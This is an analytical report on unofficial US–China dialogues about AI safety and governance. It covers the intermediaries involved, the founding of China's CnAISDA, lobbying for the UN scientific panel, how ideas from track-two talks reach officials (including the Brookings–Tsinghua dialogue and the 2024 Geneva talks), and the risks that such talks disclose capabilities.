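The Safe AI Forum, in the United States, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Fynn Heide, one of its co-founders, co-wrote a manual for this kind of work, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which drew on earlier dialogues, research on track two and the writers' own experience. It came out in the same month as the first of the International Dialogues. The Forum also holds smaller meetings that do not produce statements signed by well-known people. In March 2026 its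 researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a much older and larger think tank in Washington, and AI in China is a small part of its work. Its researchers read Chinese sources, do fieldwork and publish advice. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes the Chinese bureaucracy for American officials and warns that parts of the account are informed speculation, because outsiders can't easily see how ministries compete for authority. The day before the May 2026 Beijing summit began, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues had failed but this one could be different.

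Carnegie also runs meetings with the people it studies. In July 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres, according to Concordia. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who lead the Tsinghua centres, feature prominently in Carnegie's research on Chinese AI policy. Working with them should improve Carnegie's information, but it gives its researchers a reason to be tactful.

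The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva, concentrates on the United Nations. Its founders, Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, introduced it in 2021 on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many donors who worry about catastrophic risks. The institute's staff follow UN negotiations, comment on drafts, and brief and train diplomats. Large foreign ministries have specialists for this work, but in a small mission the diplomat who covers AI may also cover trade and health. An afternoon's training can therefore affect whether that country contributes to the discussion.

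### Counting the dialogues

In May 2024, Zhou and colleagues counted eight track 1.5 and track two dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, while China and the United States alone had at least 40 dialogues of all kinds. Zhou and colleagues also found few specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity among the participants, although biological and cyber threats are two of the dangers the Chinese and US governments might most easily discuss.

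By September 2026 Concordia's count had reached 12, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British institute. Kimmel calls the 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West and gives no fuller definition. The number appears in a passage about the two years since the official talks in Geneva, so it might cover only those years or everything since 2022. It might also leave out track 1.5.

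The counts therefore do not show that the number of dialogues has grown by half. Even with a consistent definition, the count would measure contact poorly because it treats a series of meetings as one dialogue. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already met twice by May 2024 but was counted once.

### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China had prominent scientists who worried about the same risks, but no equivalent body to send to meetings. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the events that followed, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

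The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute first surfaced publicly in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist, spoke on a panel, and several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically to the prospect. The same month, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. The decision did not specify the risks or mention an institute, but some people took it as a sign that the leadership might support one.

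Several groups then tried to become the official institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's institute. That September, Zeng named another candidate, a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", on a slide in a talk at the UN. Months passed without an announcement from the Chinese government.

The eventual answer was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), so no institution had to lose. It appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It brought together universities, BAAI and institutes under the industry ministry, and used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. The oddest member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which runs industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest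 that it was included to handle administration, or to represent economic development among so many people concerned with safety. The name also had to satisfy both the safety and development sides, so it puts safety first in English and development first in Chinese.

Supporters of the association have made strong claims for it, and outsiders have been able to check some of them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside evidence |
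|---|---|---|
| It is China's version of an AI safety institute | Fu Ying, and speakers at its events | In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. |
| The government supports it | Fu Ying | Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not identify the department. They guessed the National Development and Reform Commission. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at that commission, confirmed the support in public. |
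| Its members may be influencing China's leaders | Singer and colleagues | In April 2025 the Politburo warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. But the expert who briefed it, Zheng Nanning, is not one of the four people whom Singer and colleagues profile as builders of the association. |

Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The scientists seem to have been genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, and they succeeded partly because what they wanted also suited Beijing. The association did not begin by proposing compulsory testing of Chinese models, which would have been a harder request.

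The paper called the July 2025 World AI Conference an early test of the association's domestic influence, and the results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first major session on safety, and the organisers published an action plan that included shared testing and emergency response, but no ministry took responsibility for carrying it out. The association also released a new version of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. It added a promise to take part in international dialogue and dropped the references to AI agents and robots.

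Concordia AI reported that five more companies had joined the pledge's original 17 signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments in Seoul had kept them. Both accounts come from people who work closely with the Chinese safety community, but they give quite different impressions of the pledge.

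The history also comes from inside that circle. Elmgren and Guest had already written IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a guide to the bodies that might fill the role, and Guest co-wrote the manual for dialogues with Heide. Their account is still fairly critical, and Huo's later statement supports their guess about the ministry. But the paper describes CnAISDA as "a significant victory" for its founders, and a historian with no professional interest in cooperation might have emphasised the missing budget more.

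### Lobbying for the UN panel

Several governments and many researchers had wanted a scientific body for AI, modelled on the climate panel, for years before the UN set one up. The process that led to it began in late 2023, when the secretary-general appointed an advisory body on AI. Its Chinese members included Zeng Yi and the law professor Zhang Linghan (Singer et al.; Zhou et al.). In September 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel, and governments promised one the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the panel's size, mandate and membership, which ended with the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025.

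Intermediaries could try to influence this process by writing to the advisers, commenting on drafts of the Compact, or briefing the missions that negotiated the details. The Simon Institute mostly did the last two. Others published proposals, including an August 2024 paper from Carnegie and Concordia, listed by China Focus, on international scientific assessments of AI's risks. It came out a few weeks before governments adopted the Compact. At its launch in February 2025, CnAISDA circulated a document that called for "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment" and for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The Shanghai action plan that July called for an early start to the panel and the Global Dialogue.

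These documents show that intermediaries took part, but not that they changed the result. Governments promised a panel five months before CnAISDA existed, so CnAISDA's support came too late to have inspired the idea. The timing of the Carnegie and Concordia paper makes it a more plausible source, but the UN's own advisers were already working on the subject when it appeared, and a diplomat could have taken the proposal from them.

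Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" in the resolution is close to how the climate panel has long described its own work, so any delegate could have thought of it unaided. An unusual provision would be stronger evidence if an organisation had proposed it to a mission and the mission had then put it forward. Such cases are hard to document because governments propose amendments in their own names and have no reason to credit lobbyists. Lobbyists, however, have a reason to claim credit because their donors want results.

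An organisation that trains diplomats may also have effects that don't show in the negotiated text. A delegate who understands how developers test models can object to a bad clause or explain to their government why a panel of scientists is worth supporting. These effects are plausible, but evidence for them would have to come from the delegates.

### The autonomy dilemma

An intermediary that is close to a government can get its ideas to officials, but it also has more to lose by saying something they dislike. In a 2000 article in the journal *Security Dialogue*, the political scientist Herman Kraft called this the autonomy dilemma. He was writing about Southeast Asia, where a network of policy institutes had unusually good access to the region's foreign ministries. This access helped the institutes get proposals onto official agendas but made it harder for them to press subjects such as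 human rights.

China Focus points out that foreign colleagues can't be sure whether Chinese institutes are giving them analysis or a government message. Singer and colleagues add that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research in line with national aims.

Still, Chinese scholars do warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI. In April 2026, according to MIRI, Zeng and Xue joined a panel on existential risk with the left-wing American senator Bernie Sanders. These statements are good evidence of personal conviction but weaker evidence of independence, because a warning about the future of humanity does the Chinese government very little harm.

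Open-weight models are a better test of independence, since Chinese companies rely on them. When Fu Ying announced CnAISDA, she also disputed Bengio's warnings about such models and argued that openness makes problems easier to find. That position is technically respectable and many Western researchers share it, but it also suits Chinese industry. Outsiders cannot know whether Fu would have felt free to publish the opposite view.

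Concordia is partly independent of government. It says it takes no government money, but it advises government bodies and has held a senior expert post in an industry alliance that four central departments oversee. According to China Focus, it was also an official adviser on AI governance to the 2025 Shanghai conference. It has still published some unwelcome findings. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China's top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier safety, and that DeepSeek's technical paper lacked concrete safety measures. Concordia's comments on government policy tend to be milder than its comments on companies.

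Retired American officials have a different problem, because they can lose their access to government. Colin Kahl, who helps lead the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, was under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden. That experience makes him a good judge of how the Pentagon would read a proposal, but he probably has little access to the Trump administration. Former officials who hope to return to government may also be less independent, because they may avoid positions that would look bad at a confirmation hearing.

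Experience of government also seems to make people less hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former officials who had taken part in US–China talks, and six people from track-two and AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is too small to represent either profession, and most of the 13 people were Kimmel's own contacts. But the difference is unsurprising, since few people would keep organising dialogues they thought hopeless.

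Company staff depend on an employer more than on a government. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy published a standard for testing the security of language models. All of its listed lead authors worked for the Chinese company Ant Group, although people from Western companies and universities helped to write or review it and a companion standard. Ant's engineers know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests that Ant's products can pass. Outside reviewers are only a partial safeguard if most of them work for other companies with the same interest. Signing "in a personal capacity", as ByteDance's head of research did in Beijing, distances the company from its employee's opinions but does less to protect those opinions from the company's influence.

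Private donors can make an intermediary independent of governments. China Focus names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Open Philanthropy as another important donor in the field. It argues that private funding helped AI research contacts survive President Trump's return to office, whereas US–China climate cooperation relied on political sponsors and shrank during his first term. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was looking for grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

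A group with such funding can criticise Washington and Beijing equally, but it may hesitate to tell its donors that their priorities are wrong. The funding is likely to bias its choice of subjects. Donors who worry about catastrophe will pay for meetings about loss of control over AI before meetings about the abusive AI-generated images that trouble ministers in Southeast Asia.

The field is also small. Tse, Heide and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, all spent time at GovAI, where Kimmel did the poll. The same advice from four organisations may therefore come from one group of friends. The overlap makes meetings much easier to arrange, because people already trust each other, but their agreement should count for less.

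China Focus calls on Chinese institutes to publish their methods and let outsiders review how they are run. Asking other intermediaries for similar openness would also be reasonable. Concordia could name its clients, and Western organisers could publish each grant and any conditions on its use.

### Legitimacy, delay and the missing countries

Some critics say that these meetings make Beijing look more responsible than it is. For example, a foreign safety institute that treats CnAISDA as an equal gives it a status it has not earned by testing models. Working with CnAISDA is also legally complicated because one of its members, BAAI, is on the American government's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues answer that recognition from abroad strengthens the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophic risks, in a system that mainly rewards growth.

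Both the critics and Singer and colleagues could be right, because the same invitation can help Zeng Yi at home and improve Beijing's image abroad. Foreign institutes can partly control which effect is larger, for instance by inviting the association to present test results as well as its principles. Such an invitation would reward the members that do technical work and be harder to use as publicity.

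Either side may suspect the other of using talks to delay. Kimmel describes a group of American hawks who believe that China gives up little in negotiations and benefits when they drag on. Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues that safety talks look like "delay tactics" to whichever side thinks it is behind, so a Chinese official could suspect that Americans began raising the dangers of AI only once they had a lead to protect. Either government might also want a dialogue simply to have something to announce after a summit.

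Kimmel accepts much of the hawks' case, including China's poor record on earlier cyber and trade commitments. He replies that the two governments should deal with export controls in economic talks, stop hoping to agree about censorship, and work on the risks that threaten them both. Another defence of unofficial dialogues is that nothing, including legislation in Congress, has to stop while they take place. The objection would be serious only if a government used them as a reason to delay official talks or new rules.

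The objection that these dialogues exclude other countries is harder to answer. Most of the best-known ones connect China with the United States or Europe, and some participants think they should. In May 2026 Concordia AI summarised an article by Chinese experts who argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world to an effective system. A government in Africa or Latin America would have to live with a system it had not helped to design.

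There is a practical case for starting with the United States and China, where most developers of frontier AI are based. A channel for reporting incidents between them does not need to include all 193 UN member states. The case is much weaker for general rules or for decisions about who gets access to the technology. China Focus suggests that American and Chinese researchers should work together on training and institutions in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, with countries such as Singapore as hosts. This would be useful, but receiving training or hosting meetings does not let a country choose the agenda.

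The UN's Global Dialogue gives every member state a seat, and Beijing now offers a separate forum. In July 2026 Xi presented the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is based in Shanghai and focuses on infrastructure and skills for developing countries. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), it began with 29 signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and runs parallel to the UN process.

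More forums mean more meetings for small foreign ministries to follow, which makes briefings like the Simon Institute's more valuable and gives whoever provides them more influence. Many governments want capacity-building first, while donors to such organisations tend to care most about catastrophic risks. A delegate from a country with hardly any data centres could reasonably ask for a session on access to computing power before one on loss of control over AI.

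## Transfer: how ideas pass from unofficial talks to officials

Scholars of conflict resolution use "transfer" to mean the passage of ideas, texts or relationships from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or negotiation. Transfer can fail even when an intermediary finds the right participants, raises the money and drafts a sensible text, because no one in government may hear of it. The psychologist Ronald Fisher's 2005 definition, quoted in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022), includes both "effects", which are changes in people, such as a new attitude, and "outcomes", which are products, such as a framework for negotiations.

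Early practitioners assumed that ideas would pass from workshops into negotiations without any planning. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who ran some of the first problem-solving workshops in the 1960s, expected this because his participants were close to decision-makers and he thought the solutions would be obvious. Practitioners began to plan for transfer about a decade later, according to Carson's *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (2012). Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who brought Israelis and Palestinians together, pointed out that a workshop has to change its participants and that this change then has to affect policy. Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar of track two, calls the difficulty between these two steps "re-entry". Participants go home with views that their colleagues don't share, and the colleagues may see them as naive or disloyal.

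Agreement among participants does not ensure that their ideas reach officials, who may never read a paper that twenty experts signed. A dialogue that ends in complete disagreement can still inform policy if a participant explains to the defence ministry why the other side refused to agree.

Ideas can also pass to people other than officials. *Transfer 2.0* (2020), by Esra Çuhadar and Thania Paffenholz, extends the concept of transfer beyond workshops to national dialogues, consultations and peace commissions. Their definition covers transfer downward to the public as well as upward to negotiators. Paffenholz and Hashem add lateral transfer, from one unofficial initiative to another. Lateral transfer is probably common in AI, where many people attend several dialogues.

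### Water and Jerusalem

Israelis and Palestinians have held enough unofficial dialogues for scholars to compare them. In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Çuhadar (2009) examined four, on water and on Jerusalem, and found mostly similarities. Organisers on both subjects relied mainly on working with influential people, and they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. One might expect experts to have much more influence on water, which is a fairly technical subject, than on Jerusalem, which involves sovereignty and religion.

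Suppose experts from both sides measure an aquifer together. If the negotiators then stop arguing about how much water it holds, the experts have helped the process. If the negotiators also adopt the experts' formula for sharing the water, the experts have influenced the outcome.

Çuhadar found only one successful transfer to an outcome. In that case the organisers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing to act. Organisers control only the first. One success isn't enough to establish whether all three conditions are necessary, but it suggests that a well-run dialogue can fail for reasons outside its organisers' control.

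In both cases, one barrier was that people and ideas from the unofficial talks reached one side's official team more than the other's. For example, if only one delegation includes people who took part in the talks, it may propose an idea that participants from both sides wrote together, and the other delegation may mistake it for an opponent's demand.

A larger survey gives less detail about each dialogue but a better sense of ordinary practice. For *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (2012), Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and interviewed 19 organisers. The organisers did little strategic planning for transfer. They shared beliefs about what made it work, but nobody had validated them. Transfer required more than recruiting influential people, since organisers and participants had to take further steps and the official negotiators had to be willing to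 listen.

The number of projects meant to produce proposals fell from 28 during the Oslo years to nine after the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, while the number meant to build relationships stayed at 14. Violence made all such meetings harder, but organisers may also have seen little point in drafting terms when nobody was negotiating.

Paffenholz and Hashem found the same problem in Yemen and Syria through 31 interviews and through workshops with 25 participants. People tried to transfer ideas but mostly failed, mainly because the official talks had stalled. Irregular funding and poor coordination between organisers made things worse, and some participants, especially women, feared for their safety. Interviewees tended to describe even the successes vaguely. Participants in AI dialogues between China and the United States face much less danger, but those dialogues also went about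 two years without an official negotiation to feed into.

### Routes into government

Organisers can brief officials before a meeting. Before the track-two talks in Thailand in May 2024, the American team discussed its plans with the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices, according to DefenseScoop. Such a briefing lets officials say which questions they want answered and makes them less likely to suspect the experts of conducting their own foreign policy.

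Some organisers also let officials watch. Xiao and Zhu (2024) recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that Brookings and Tsinghua invited official observers to their dialogue and sent summary reports to government departments. An observer can notice hesitations that a summary would leave out, but participants may be more careful when they know an official is listening.

Debriefings after unofficial talks are often informal. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that former officials "can just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer", and could only hope that the same was happening on the Chinese side. These conversations are quick and private, but they depend on the old colleagues still being in their jobs, and they leave no record for researchers or the colleagues' successors.

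Chinese officials had at least one other way to find out. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. Soviet surveillance of the Pugwash delegates probably had a similar effect.

A published paper can reach officials whom none of the participants know, including those in the next administration. But its authors must be able to defend every sentence in public, so they may leave out the concession that would most interest a negotiator.

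Ideas reach government most directly when a participant takes a government job, as Bundy and Wiesner did under Kennedy after the Harvard–MIT arms-control seminar. It also helps when former officials join the talks. One of them, Colin Kahl, now leads the American delegation in the Brookings dialogue. Other participants move to industry bodies. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, later became head of the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by leading AI companies.

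Routes that depend on people are also the most vulnerable to political change. When the White House changes parties, an American delegation can lose most of its contacts at once while its Chinese counterpart keeps its own. That would create an asymmetry like the one Çuhadar found between Israelis and Palestinians.

Çuhadar and Dayton call methods of this kind "insider" strategies, as opposed to "outsider" strategies that try to persuade the public, usually through the media. The main AI dialogues have used insider strategies almost exclusively, so they have few alternatives when officials stop listening.

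### Advice to organisers

In their 2023 manual, Guest and colleagues had a particular kind of meeting in mind: mostly technical experts, from at least China and the United States, discussing catastrophic risks from AI. Much of their advice concerns what happens in the room, but several points affect whether anything leaves it:

- Don't run the meeting as a negotiation. Participants should work on questions together, preferably technical ones that have clearer answers than political ones.
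- Make sure that participants understand how little influence some of them have. Otherwise, when a company does the opposite of what its scientist argued for, the others may conclude that the scientist was insincere.
- Keep confidential who said what, partly so that a good proposal doesn't become controversial because of the person who suggested it.
- Consider announcing only some of the participants' names, but do not try to hide the list from governments. Guest and colleagues think this would be neither possible nor desirable.
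- Consider publishing a summary. If Chinese and American developers each know that experts on the other side are worried, they have less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that their rivals will.
- Use funders without a party allegiance or a strong line on either country, and consider inviting people from third countries. Officials may otherwise see the meeting as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and participants could lose credibility at home.

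Confidentiality can help ideas reach officials, because an official can adopt an anonymous idea without seeming to take it from a foreigner or a political opponent. But it can also reduce a meeting's authority. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

Guest and colleagues chose three past cases as models: the Pugwash conferences, Asilomar and a series of workshops on AI ethics and governance. They also used handbooks written mainly for violent conflicts, and they acknowledge having little experience of safety dialogues. Their recommendations are sensible but, like the beliefs of the Israeli–Palestinian organisers, largely untested.

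### Brookings and Tsinghua, 2019 to 2026

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, is a good case for studying transfer because participants on both sides have described it in public. CISS began studying AI and national security in 2018. In July 2019 it held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing, after which Brookings proposed a regular dialogue to Fu Ying, who chaired CISS. Xiao Qian gave this account at the event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019.

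Xiao and Zhu name Fu and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, as the project's founders. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire behind the Minderoo Foundation, traces it to an earlier conversation he had with "a very senior leader". Both accounts can be true. Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' spring 2024 commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

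Meserole recalled that people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race. In 2016 the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at Go, a game many people had expected to remain too hard for computers. The organisers worried that each country would build up military AI without understanding the other's intentions. They started with two countries because, in Meserole's view, restraint on nuclear weapons had also begun between two powers and spread from there.

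The teams met about twice a year. They had met nine times by February 2024, 11 times by January 2025, and 14 times by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). They met in third countries when they could and online during the pandemic. A pool of more than 20 experts supported the Chinese delegation and held its own meetings between rounds.

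In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought military AI could fail. Meserole considers the memos among the most useful things the dialogue produced. If American planners believe that the Chinese military doesn't understand the technology's faults and will deploy it regardless, they have a reason to cut corners too, and Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew about the faults. Meserole thinks this helped to answer people who wanted to rush weapons into service, but did not name anyone who changed their mind.

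The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote the American scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The experts began with short hypothetical cases and later played full games in mixed American and Chinese teams. The exercises covered autonomous weapons, disinformation, AI in space and the deep ocean, language models that advise commanders, and the risk of nuclear use. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals revealed what each side feared most.

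The teams published nothing for the first few years. By spring 2024, Brookings could list several views they shared. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. They also agreed that people should exercise appropriate oversight of these weapons, and that a person must always make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon.

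The glossaries followed from August 2024, and members of both delegations later published proposals together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of the American team divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effects and response. Kahl suggests in reply that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. He also wants a way to verify that a message on a crisis line is not an AI-generated fake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replies that technical measures won't last without political trust, and warns that a human supposedly in control of a weapon may only be giving formal approval.

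What the experts agreed on is sometimes unclear. In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms", but Brookings wrote at about the same time that the teams were comparing their governments' definitions and had not tried to agree on shared ones. The consensus may have been about which terms to define. An official who read only one of these accounts could easily have misjudged how far the dialogue had progressed.

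Xiao said that new sanctions made meetings harder to hold and that tension between the countries limited progress, although she thought the dialogue had met its original aims. Schneider noted that the United States had already published policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for China's, which left the two teams with unequal material to discuss. The two teams also had different expectations of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted in January 2025 that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that experts within China disagreed fiercely. On the Brookings podcast in 2026, Ryan Hass of Brookings called progress "very jagged" and said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

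### From the experts to the presidents

Participants have linked unofficial dialogue to two official acts. On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Lima statement as the first time the two countries' leaders formally ruled out letting AI make that decision.

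The dialogue contributed to either act only if the experts had the idea first, their governments heard it from them, and officials recommended it to the presidents partly for that reason. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

| Link | AI talks, November 2023 | Nuclear statement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The experts held the idea first | Participants' word. Brookings wrote afterwards that the teams had hoped to prepare the way for official talks. | A document. Brookings published the principle in spring 2024. |
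| Governments heard it from them | Participants' word. Xiao and Zhu mention observers and summary reports. | Participants' word, and only about reporting in general. |
| Officials recommended it partly for that reason | One anonymous participant's word, about track two in general. | Only the order of events. |
| The presidents agreed to it | Official announcements. | A White House statement. |

The anonymous participant at the 2024 meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" to come out of the California summit without track two. The participant argued that because AI is so complicated, officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This account is plausible, but DefenseScoop did not identify the organisers of the Thailand meeting, so the remark is not evidence about Brookings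 and Tsinghua in particular.

Officials also had more obvious reasons to discuss AI in November 2023. ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to it, and American and Chinese officials had both attended the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier. Biden and Xi were trying to stabilize a bad relationship and needed things to announce. An official could have proposed AI as a topic without knowing about any track-two dialogue.

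The start of the nuclear case is better documented, because the experts' agreement was published at least six months before the presidents' own. Kahl told the Brookings event in January 2025 that the nuclear principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that the participants were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement, but Forrest more or less did, telling the same audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That claim can't be right as stated, because Brookings had published the principle months before the first glossary appeared.

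Washington did not need the dialogue to persuade it, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear use. In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. It is less clear why Beijing agreed. Chinese experts may have told their government that the Americans were serious, or the American team may have told the White House that China would probably say yes. Either message would have been useful, but there is no public evidence of either. Beijing could also have agreed simply because the statement did not require it to give anything up. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval, and the two presidents did not say how either country would check the other's compliance.

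In the 2026 Tsinghua collection, Sun, who took part in the dialogue, describes the Lima statement without crediting unofficial talks for it. He treats track two as a supplement that helps build agreement among experts. His account is more modest than Forrest's and fits the evidence better.

After Lima, ideas also moved from the presidents to the experts. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposed adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems. Sun suggested asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and using track-two talks to work out which other strategic weapons it might cover. The presidents' agreement gave the experts a starting point that was much easier to build on than a shared view among private individuals.

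### The handover that failed in Geneva

The official talks the presidents had promised took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings had written a few weeks earlier that officials were about to "pick up the baton" from the experts. The talks were the dialogue's clearest opportunity yet to pass ideas to officials, but the governments arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

According to Singer, the American technical experts wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted relief from export controls on AI chips. The Americans would not trade chips for safety promises. In Geopolitechs' fuller account, the delegations were somewhat more alike. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, so it had diplomats too. Officials from China's science, industry, planning and internet agencies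 supported its foreign ministry.

The choice of who led each delegation reflected an important difference in purpose. Beijing put the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than its usual AI governance negotiators. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, as climate talks had once been. The American delegation's leaders specialised in technology and national security and wanted a channel for managing particular risks. They complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. China also wanted the UN at the centre of global rules, which the United States did not endorse.

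The meeting produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs thought the tone fairly positive for a first encounter, and both governments called the talks constructive. In 2026, Hass called them "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". His judgement looks more accurate, because the two governments held no second round before Biden left office. The American election can't have helped, and Xiao and Zhu had warned beforehand about the uncertainty surrounding it.

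The unofficial experts had some of the information that the planners needed. Brookings recommended that the governments discuss military uses of AI, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Xiao and Zhu, writing in April, thought that military AI was probably too sensitive for the agenda and that general questions of governance had a better chance. The two teams had been meeting for more than four years but expected different things from the official talks, and each could have warned its own government about the difference. Either they did not, or the officials planning the talks could not act on the warning.

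The experts' ideas may also have gone to the wrong offices. Paffenholz and Hashem suggest that organisers ask what they want to transfer, to whom, and how. Brookings and Tsinghua had worked mostly on weapons. That work is useful chiefly to defence ministries, but neither country's defence ministry led its delegation in Geneva. The separate group in Thailand had its contacts at the Pentagon and happened to meet in the same week as the officials, too late to help them.

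Better transfer of ideas to officials could have exposed the disagreement over chips in advance, but could not have settled it. Hass advised the two governments to align their agendas before the 2026 talks. Unofficial experts can help because they can ask each side what it wants from a meeting without committing anyone to provide it.

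## Disclosure: what rivals can discuss without giving secrets away

Intermediaries want ideas from a dialogue to reach officials in both countries, but some information would do harm if a rival had it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two such risks in unofficial talks between the United States and China. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities (dual-use ones have both beneficial and harmful applications). The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's or company's existing systems are.

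### How a talk about safety can help a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how proliferation could happen. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, whatever their purpose. A scientist who explained an unpublished improvement to the method would help a rival build a model that is both safer and more useful, including for military work.

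A researcher can disclose a lab's capabilities without giving any technical detail. Suppose a company's scientist mentions that the lab has started red teaming its models (attacking them to find weaknesses) for one dangerous skill. Others in the room may conclude that the models are close to having that skill, even though they have learned nothing about how to build one that does. That conclusion could be wrong, and their governments might act on it.

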